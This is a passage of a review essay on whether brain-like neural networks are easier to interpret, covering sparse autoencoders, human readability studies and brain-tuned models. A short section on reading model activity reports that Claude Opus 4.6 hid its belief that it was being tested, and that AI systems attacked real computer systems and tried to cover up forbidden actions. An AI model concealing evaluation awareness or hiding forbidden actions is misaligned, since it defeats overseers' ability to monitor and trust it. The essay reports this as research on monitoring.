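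Some of the score also comes from elimination. If the weakly activating images are all of corn, a volunteer can reject a new picture of corn without any idea what the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no clue to what it responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent. Subtracting the elimination scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

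### More features than units

The 2023 study assumed that each unit represents one feature, but many units seem to respond to several unrelated things, much as neurons with mixed selectivity respond to combinations. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of unit activity.

Suppose a network has only two units but needs to represent danger, a red light and a watermark. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

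| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Watermark | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Danger and red light | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Each feature alone produces a different pattern, and so does each pair. But the pattern for all three is the same as for none, so the scheme works only if all three rarely occur together. A person who studied unit 1 alone would find that it responds to each of the three features and would have trouble labelling it.

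In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a real vision network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activity for a picture containing both. Adding the pixels of the two pictures does not give as good a match, so the network's processing must make the features add up.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate features. It is a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Training adjusts it to minimise

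$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ entries of } z \text{ above zero}$$

where $x$ is the layer's activity, each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $z$ lists how active each feature is. In the example, a sparse autoencoder that had learned the three directions would express (0.5, 0.87) as danger plus a red light. Klindt and colleagues explain that mathematical theory guarantees such a recovery if the features are sparse enough and the network combines them linearly, along with some other assumptions.

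Colin and colleagues trained one of these autoencoders on each of six vision networks, and the reconstructions captured between 71 and 90 per cent of the variation in the original activity. When they retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points, only 50 to 84 per cent of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second set. A feature may therefore reflect the autoencoder as well as the network.

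Re-expressing activity in this way can make it much easier to read without making it better at predicting the brain. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared two ways of representing words as lists of numbers, a dense one with most numbers in use for every word and a sparse one. Both predicted fMRI recordings and human behaviour about equally well. In a word-intrusion task, people then had to spot the word that did not belong among words that scored highly on the same dimension. Their precision was 46 per cent with the dense representation and 92 per cent with the sparse one.

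This is a real case of what the rotated danger and red-light units showed in theory. A researcher who knew only how well each representation predicted the brain could not have guessed that one was twice as readable as the other. But the study compared only two representations of words, so it can't show whether brain-likeness and readability tend to go together across many networks.

### Human-like categories and readable features

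Colin and colleagues came closest to testing that tendency. They asked whether networks that agree more with people about which things are similar also have features that people can read more easily. They studied six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled images. ViT-S is small, and ViT-B is about the same size as the other four networks. Those four were *foundation models*, which are trained on very large collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

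Colin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the last layer of each network, 3,840 from ViT-S and 7,680 from each of the others. They selected the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of each of 559 photographs, which covered a wide range of categories. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per network. Participants saw each feature as a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active.

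There were two tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A fixed rule such as "the click must land in the brightest tenth" would be unfair, because some features are active over a small spot and others over half the picture. Colin and colleagues therefore set the score to 0.5 for a click on a pixel with average activity. For clicks above the average, it was

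$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

where $p$ is the share of pixels with activity no higher than at the click, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the average activity. If the average is at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. In the other task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence. One computer model measured how well the description fitted the photographs, and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

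The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed attention checks. The table gives the typical scores, with the clicking score multiplied by 100.

| Network | Clicking (average pixel = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
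| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were less readable than ViT-B on the first three measures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on clicking and agreement. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

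Colin and colleagues then compared readability with three kinds of human alignment. The first was whether a network relied on the same parts of an image as people. The second was whether it agreed with people about fine distinctions, such as how similar two butterfly species are. The third was whether it agreed about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. They used two datasets for each kind of similarity. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the result for *locality*, how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image.

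| Property of the network | Correlation with clicking | Correlation with fit of description |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same parts of images as people | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Broad similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The broad-similarity results are the best evidence that representational alignment makes legibility more likely. This is plausibly because people can name categories like "animal" or "vehicle", so a feature that groups things as people do is easier to describe than one that groups a spider with a blade of grass. The kind of likeness matters, since agreement with people about fine distinctions had no clear relationship with legibility.

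The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only six networks. With so few, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.98. Colin and colleagues also tested five measures of human alignment against three measures of readability, with no clear reason to expect one in particular to succeed. Only the correlations with THINGS were statistically significant, and the same relationship was weaker in the Levels dataset.

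Locality could also explain the result. Colin and colleagues measured it for each heatmap with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of their activities and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap with four pixels, $H$ is 1 if all the activity is in one pixel, 0 if it is spread evenly, and about 0.74 if the activities are 3, 1, 0 and 0. It's easier to tell what a feature detects when it picks out a dog's ear than when it is active over most of the picture. If networks with concentrated features also happen to agree with people about broad categories, the agreement need not be what makes them readable. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate the two. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between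 how concentrated a unit's activity was and how easily people could read it, but they compared single units and not whole networks.

Training on labels is another possible cause. People chose the labels, so a network that learns them is likely to develop features that match human categories. The feature selection method may also have favoured ViT-S and ViT-B, because it picked the features that mattered most for labelling photographs.

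Capability does not seem to explain the link. Networks that were better at classifying images or outlining objects were, if anything, less readable, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.77. None of these was significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and readability are unrelated, but six networks are too few to rule out a sizeable trade-off. DINOv3 is an encouraging case. It is among the most capable of the six, its training favors local features, and people could read it about as well as CLIP and much better than DINOv2 on the clicking task.

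The study did not use brain recordings, so it doesn't directly show that brain-like networks are more readable. A high brain score might come from the broad categories that were associated with readability, or from fine visual detail that was not. The study also tested only whether people could tell where a feature was active and what it represented, not whether they could explain how the network computed or used it.

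### Readability scores for untrained networks

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers who study language models often use a language model instead. The model is given passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses that description to predict whether the feature is active on marked words in other passages. If its predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high *automated interpretability* score.

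In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random parameters, including one taken before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

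The control scored near chance, as expected. But in many settings, particularly with the larger models, the random models scored close to the trained one. A random network cannot do anything useful with language, so the features behind its scores cannot have been part of a useful computation.

The likely explanation is that a random network still gives the word "river" similar numbers each time. A sparse autoencoder can pick out that pattern, and a judge can accurately describe the feature as "the word river". To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

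$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $i$. A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained model, which suggests that the trained model's later features were more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim that the usual scores can't show whether sparse autoencoders have found anything of interest in a trained model, though they may still find something.

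Untrained GPT2-XL's brain scores were misleading in a similar way, because they came from sentence length and position. In principle, a researcher could therefore find a network both brain-like and readable when both scores came from simple properties of the text. Any study that uses automated scores to test whether more brain-like networks are more readable needs to include untrained networks for comparison.

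### Networks trained to predict the mouse brain

Some researchers train networks directly on brain recordings. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. It needed little extra data to do the same for a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

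Although the network predicts so well, how it does so is not obvious. Like other deep networks, it computes its predictions with a great many learned parameters that nobody chose. But researchers have learned about neurons by using such networks for experiments that would take far too long with a living animal.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues used an earlier network of this kind to find the images that most excite neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (*Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, 2019). For each neuron, a computer adjusted an image step by step to raise the network's predicted response, the same method that interpretability researchers use to generate synthetic images for a unit. Walker and colleagues then showed the images to the same mice, and the neurons responded more strongly to them than to comparison images. Many of the optimized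 images had complex shapes and looked quite different from the striped patterns of Gabor filters, which textbooks had long treated as ideal for this area.

In their study of wiring in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, Ding and colleagues used a predictive network whose structure separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. They found that neurons were more likely to connect if they responded to similar features, but not if they responded to similar locations. Separating these two properties would have been much harder with the recordings alone.

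As with the salamander's retina, researchers could study the network because they had access to it, not because it resembled a brain. They could compute the effect of any change to an image, and engineers had given the network separate parts for "what" and "where". The findings describe what neurons respond to, but people still do not know how the network, or the cortex, computes those responses.

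### Labels for neurons in language models

Researchers now disagree about how readable large networks are without a sparse autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence using InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), in which one unit responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the unit was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

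Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to a unit's tendency to start detecting related things during training. For example, a neuron in a language model that began by detecting "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final version would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern design changes, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version's last layer. Engineers had introduced these changes to help deep networks learn, not to make them more like brains. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately.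 Cammarata presents these estimates as preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that weak activity matters, since people no longer understood a unit well when they had to judge images that produced less extreme activity.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at Goodfire, tested neurons more systematically. It switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer language model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activity that is easiest to describe. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text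 with 95 per cent accuracy.

Distinguishing a strongly activating passage from random text is fairly easy, like the easiest trials with images, so Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test. They removed a neuron from a language model, which made the model worse, and replaced it with activity simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activity, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. But AI models both wrote and applied the descriptions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well people would do.

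*Media Monitor* also reports criticism of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have a simple description, because knowing what each part represents is different from knowing how the parts work together.

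Suppose two networks each have units that researchers have correctly labelled "danger" and "red light". One network calls an ambulance whenever someone is in danger, and the other does so only if there is no red light. The labels are the same in both, so researchers can only tell the networks apart by tracing how later units use the two features. Two features have only four combinations to check, but thirty have more than a billion, and language models have far more than thirty features.

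Tigges and colleagues take some steps from labelling neurons towards explaining how they work. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases where the neuron was strongly active by these connections. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. This makes it more realistic to explain particular circuits, but it does not yet explain how a whole language model works.

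### Reading thoughts without a full explanation

Other tools translate a language model's activity into words without first dividing it into features or neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a list of activity values in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

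This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and in principle the two copies could develop a private code. But in tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

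The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It uses one linear conversion at each layer, calculated by averaging how small changes in activity affect the model's output across many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that gives less weight to groups of positions that produce poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact the model needs for its answer but never writes down.

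Like brain decoders, these tools can show what a system is representing at a given moment without showing how it arrived at that representation. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its situation as a test, but predicting what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation would probably require knowing more about the mechanism.

Major laboratories have shifted towards the first kind of question. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that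 could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise them by reading what they write. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know the models' reasoning at the time. The other part is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has worked better than expected. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring its models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

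## Networks trained to match brains or human judgements

Colin and colleagues found a link between human-like categories and readable features in six networks. Because the networks differed in many ways, this link does not show how making one network more human-like would affect its readability. An experiment could test that, and researchers have already altered many networks to match brains or human judgements more closely. Most of them wanted networks that were harder to fool or better at predicting brain activity, so they measured those properties rather than readability.

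*How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of putting neuroscience into a network. Researchers can build in something neuroscientists have already concluded, such as how V1 neurons respond to edges, or they can train the network on the recordings themselves. A part built from a conclusion comes with an explanation, but a network trained on raw recordings may match a brain in ways that nobody can describe.

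### A first stage copied from V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced the VOneNet family of vision networks in 2020, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They had noticed that networks that better matched the primary visual cortex (V1) were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. They therefore gave several standard networks a first stage that simulates V1 and stays fixed during training. This stage combines Gabor filters, two standard kinds of V1 response and random variation like that of real neurons. On a benchmark that combined adversarial attacks with common kinds of image damage, VOneNets did 18 per cent better than the networks they were based on.

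People can explain every unit in this first stage as a detector of stripes, because its designers took the formula from a classical model of V1. The rest of the model is an ordinary trained network, and a robustness benchmark doesn't show whether that part became easier to interpret.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the benefit came from resembling V1 closely or just from using Gabor filters. They built two versions of the network's first stage. In one, filter sizes and stripe widths occurred as often as they do in primate V1. In the other, every value within the same range was equally likely. On damaged images, the version that matched V1 was 7.85 per cent more accurate than a standard network. The uniform version was 8.72 per cent less accurate than the matched one, so it had no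 advantage over the standard network.

A close match to V1 therefore mattered for robustness but not for legibility. Individual filters are equally easy to describe in both versions because they follow a simple formula, however well their overall mix matches V1.

Barbulescu and colleagues also investigated why the two versions behaved differently. They grouped filters with similar properties and estimated each group's influence on the next stage:

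$$\text{impact} = \text{number of filters} \times \text{mean activity} \times \text{mean size of outgoing weights}$$

Training gave similar groups similar outgoing weights in both versions (correlation 0.75), but the groups' impacts were almost unrelated (0.18). In the uniform version, much of the influence came from small filters tuned to very fine stripes, which respond strongly and are rare in V1. This modest circuit analysis was possible because every filter had a known size and stripe width.

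The effect of the V1 stage also depends on what comes after it. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) found that the stage made a ResNet18 network 10.3 per cent more accurate on damaged images but a VGG16 network only 2.8 per cent more accurate. When they put a simulated retina in front of the V1 stage, the gains rose to 18.1 and 20.7 per cent, though accuracy on undamaged images fell slightly. Even a perfect understanding of the V1 stage would not have been enough to predict how much it would help each network.

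### Training on recordings from visual cortex

To train a network on recordings, researchers usually add a second goal to its ordinary task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{brain}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors on the task, $L_{\text{brain}}$ measures how badly it matches the recordings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six monkeys and trained networks to match the recordings while still recognising objects. The resulting networks varied in their similarity to IT cortex, which was measured on animals left out of the training. The more similar a network was, the more its pattern of mistakes resembled people's. The networks also became more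 resistant to adversarial attacks. These benefits carried over to a different style of image but not to kinds of object missing from the training recordings.

In a larger study with recordings from monkeys and people, Gokce and colleagues obtained smaller changes. Training a ViT-S network on recordings raised its average brain score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The larger ViT-L's brain score rose from 0.539 to 0.547. The improvement was real, since it often carried over from one kind of recording to another and a control with mismatched recordings did not reproduce it. But the change in brain-likeness was so small that a careful test with volunteers would probably find no difference in readability, even if the two are related.

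Some training methods make a network more brain-like without brain data. In *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) trained copies of one network on rotated images, adversarially altered images, or both. Their average Brain-Score combines scores for four visual areas and for behaviour.

| Extra training | ImageNet accuracy | Average Brain-Score | Behaviour score |
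|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.05% | 0.442 | 0.500 |
| Rotated images | 79.22% | 0.458 | 0.547 |
| Adversarial images | 64.60% | 0.462 | 0.441 |
| Both | 73.53% | 0.488 | 0.562 |

Berrios and Deza also altered photographs until the last of these networks misclassified them as a different object. The changes looked to them like parts of that object, whereas changes that fool an ordinary network tend to look like noise. This suggests that the network used features people can recognise. But they judged only a few images by eye, and they note that nobody had tested the effect rigorously with people. Even if the features did become more recognisable, adversarial training could have caused both that and the higher Brain-Score.

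Adversarial training does not reliably make networks more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkeys' V4 and IT cortex, using a measure that focuses on task-relevant information. Adversarial training made the networks much less similar to ordinary networks but no more similar to the brain. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured how sensitive individual sites in IT cortex are to tiny changes in an image, and suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those sites. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network need not sort objects into categories as people do.

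### Brain-tuning speech and language models

Mariya Toneva's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems trains models on recordings of brain activity from people listening to or reading stories, a method it calls *brain-tuning*. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied it to three families of models that take speech as input. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories. Brain-tuning improved predictions of new recordings from language areas by about 30 per cent for two families, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for the third, Whisper. Training on recordings shuffled in blocks made the predictions worse, so the improvement depended on pairing the speech with the correct brain activity.

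Before brain-tuning, such models predicted language areas largely from the sounds of speech. To measure this reliance, Moussa and colleagues removed information about sounds from a model's activity and calculated how much of the brain score disappeared:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

If a score of 0.40 falls to 0.10, $R$ is 75 per cent. Brain-tuning lowered $R$ in language areas for all three model families, including Whisper. The models' later layers also changed how they arranged words, shifting from placing "divine" near "divide", which sounds similar, towards placing it near "god", which is related in meaning.

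Brain-tuning might well make a model easier to interpret, because concepts may be easier to find in a model that groups words by meaning. But a model that relies less on speech sounds could also be harder to explain in full, because phoneticians can define those sounds exactly, while nobody can do the same for most meanings. Moussa and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the models, so either effect is possible.

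In The Transmitter, Toneva writes that brain-tuned models begin to process features of speech "that we haven't even identified yet". Neuroscientists can study these models to form hypotheses about the auditory cortex, but the quote also implies that the models became more brain-like by acquiring features that nobody could name. Toneva therefore wants interpretability tools, and describes a case that required one. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which is odd because they have never received any sound. Toneva's group suspected that the models were representing the number of letters in each word, which tends to rise with the number of sounds. When the researchers located and disrupted the information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

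Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained speech models on three people's brain recordings at once. The tuned models predicted brain activity up to 50 per cent better than the original models, and needed only a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original models' predictions for that person. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI also improves prediction of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so the models are not merely learning quirks of the scanner.

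Brain-tuning also made the speech models better at two speech tasks, but Moussa and Toneva got about the same improvement by training them on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model. These tasks may require only a good source of information about language, whether a brain or another network. However, training on Llama 2 did not reproduce the way gains in brain prediction grew with more data.

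Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, also deliberately made models less brain-like. They added a second output to BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, and trained that output to predict fMRI recordings of people reading. At the same time, they adjusted the rest of each model to make that prediction fail without making the model worse at predicting words. A control version went through the same procedure with the recordings in the wrong order, and a third version learned to match the recordings.

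They then used more than 200 datasets to test whether a simple classifier could recover linguistic facts, such as a word's part of speech, from each model's activity. Overall, the classifier did worse on the less brain-like models than on the controls, although the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent. It did better on the brain-tuned models than on the controls in every setting. In some settings, however, it did better on the original models, which had none of this training, than on the brain-tuned ones.

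This experiment comes fairly close to testing legibility, because categories people already use were easier to extract from the more brain-like models. But a computer extracted them using labelled examples, and a person examining an unfamiliar model has neither the labels nor an account of how the model arrived at them. The control is also imperfect. Brains respond to language, so removing the information that predicts brain activity necessarily removes linguistic information, while shuffled recordings give the procedure little to remove. A stricter control would remove a similar amount of some other kind of information. Even so, the design suits a study of readability, because it uses nearly the same procedure to make one model more brain-like, less brain-like or neither.

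### Maps and modules

Designers of *topographic* networks copy the brain's layout by placing units on a simulated sheet and training neighbours to respond alike. Mineault and colleagues hoped this layout would make networks easier to interpret. *TopoNets* (2025) describes vision networks of this kind that develop separate patches for faces, bodies and scenes, as the visual cortex does, and that predict brain activity about as well as an earlier topographic design. It also describes language models whose units cluster by how long a stretch of text they respond to, and some recordings suggest a similar arrangement in the brain's language areas.

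*Topoformer* (2025) reports that such maps helped its researchers see what parts of a language model were selective for. It also reports that units representing several distinct concepts remain a problem, and that the researchers could not easily interpret the dimensions along which the map was organised. They had the same difficulty with the map of the human language network, and this similarity between the model and the brain did not make either easier to interpret.

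A readable map would still save a lot of work. On a sheet of 10,000 units, a researcher might label 100 patches instead of 10,000 units, then switch off the face patch to see what the network could no longer do. But the labels would not explain how the network distinguishes a face from a clock. If someone moved every unit to a random place on the sheet but kept all its connections, the map would be gone, yet the network would compute exactly what it did before. The layout therefore helps a researcher find the parts worth studying, but it makes the computation simpler only if the training that produced the layout also simplified the connections.

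*Brain-inspired modular training* simplifies the connections directly. Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed it in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), taking the idea from the brain's tendency to keep its wiring short. They gave each unit a position and penalised connections for both strength and length, roughly as follows:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

A connection of strength $w_{ij} = 0.5$ adds 0.5 to the sum if its length $d_{ij}$ is 1, and 2 if its length is 4. Units could also swap places if that reduced the sum. Most connections shrank to almost nothing, and the rest formed modules visible in a simple drawing of the network. For small tasks such as computing a formula, the drawing showed how the network had broken the problem into parts.

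Here a constraint borrowed from the brain made the computation itself easier to explain, which no map of selectivity does. But the networks were very small, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether such networks predict brain activity better than ordinary ones. A network with few connections is easier to trace than one with many, regardless of how brains are wired.

### Training on human similarity judgements

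In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks on people's judgements instead of brain recordings. They trained one network to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used its outputs on a much larger set of pictures to train other vision networks. The resulting networks matched people's judgements of both fine and broad similarities more closely and generalised better on a range of standard tasks.

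This training changes how well a network agrees with people about broad categories, which Colin and colleagues found to go with readability. The Levels dataset they used comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues' project. To test whether the agreement causes the readability, researchers could give volunteers the clicking and description tasks for the same network before and after the training. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested similarity judgements and performance, not readability, so the question remains open.

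The answer is not obvious, because a network can come to agree with people about similarity without any change in what its units represent. Suppose a network has one unit for danger, $a$, and one for a red light, $b$, and people consider danger three times as important as the light when they compare scenes. Training could make the network match them by tripling the activity of the first unit, so that the distance between two scenes becomes

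$$\sqrt{9(\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

The network's similarity judgements are now human-like, but both units were already easy to read and are no easier now. If each unit had mixed several features, stretching its activity would not have separated them. Training that reorganised the features into categories such as "animal" and "vehicle" might change how easy the units are to read, but similarity judgements alone can't show whether training reorganised the features or only stretched the units' activity.

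Researchers can also vary agreement with human judgements and brain prediction somewhat independently. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts with models that predict eight people's fMRI responses to photographs. It then trains them to reflect human similarity judgements, either from people in general or from the person whose responses the model predicts, and uses a frozen copy of each original model to limit changes in its brain predictions. Testing the models' readability as well could help show which kind of likeness affects it.

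### Separating brain-likeness from simplicity

Brains have sparse activity, short wiring and specialised modules, features that would make almost any system easier to explain. If a sparse, brain-like network is readable, the sparsity alone may explain why. Murphy and colleagues' sparse word representation and Cammarata's retrained vision network already provide evidence that readability can improve for reasons other than brain-likeness.

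To find out whether brain-likeness adds anything, a researcher could train four versions of one network on the same task:

| Version | Sparsity penalty | Brain recordings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Shuffled |
| B | No | Correct |
| C | Yes | Shuffled |
| D | Yes | Correct |

Suppose volunteers then try to predict where features will be active and score 70 for A, 71 for B, 85 for C and 86 for D. Sparsity has added 15 points, and the correct recordings have added 1. If D had scored 95 instead, brain-likeness would have added 10 points in the sparse networks and 1 point in the others.

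The researcher would have to make sure the four versions were equally good at the task, because training on recordings can lower accuracy. The researcher would also have to check the brain scores. If the sparsity penalty raised the brain score by itself, the difference between A and C would reflect both sparsity and brain-likeness. To separate the two, the researcher could use Merlin and Toneva's method and train C away from the recordings until its score matched A's. The same design would work for modularity or a topographic layout, and a researcher more interested in mechanisms than in features could replace the volunteers' task with tracing a circuit.

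A high brain score does not imply a readable network, because rotating a sparse network's activity can destroy the sparsity without changing the score. One could object that sparsity is part of being brain-like, so holding it constant removes what might make brains useful as a model. This is a fair point about the brain as a source of ideas, such as short wiring. But an engineer who wants a readable network can add the sparsity penalty directly and measure the result, without recording from a brain.

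## Whether shared representations bring shared values

A network could closely match brain recordings and have features that people can easily interpret without anyone having checked its goals. Some of the best evidence on whether similar representations lead to similar values comes from people, whose brains resemble one another far more than they resemble any network.

### Similar brains, different priorities

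In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) used an online game to collect about 40 million choices from players in 233 countries and territories. In the game, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player decides whom it should spare. Overall, players preferred to save more lives over fewer and people over pets. But the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia than in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

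The players were volunteers, so the results don't describe whole populations. Players everywhere could presumably tell a child from a pensioner, but they disagreed about how much age should count. Moral philosophers disagree too, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that a universally aligned AI agent is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being. Minai instead proposes an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

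People probably agree as broadly as they do in the game partly because their brains are alike, but also because they have similar bodies and built-in drives and grow up among other people.

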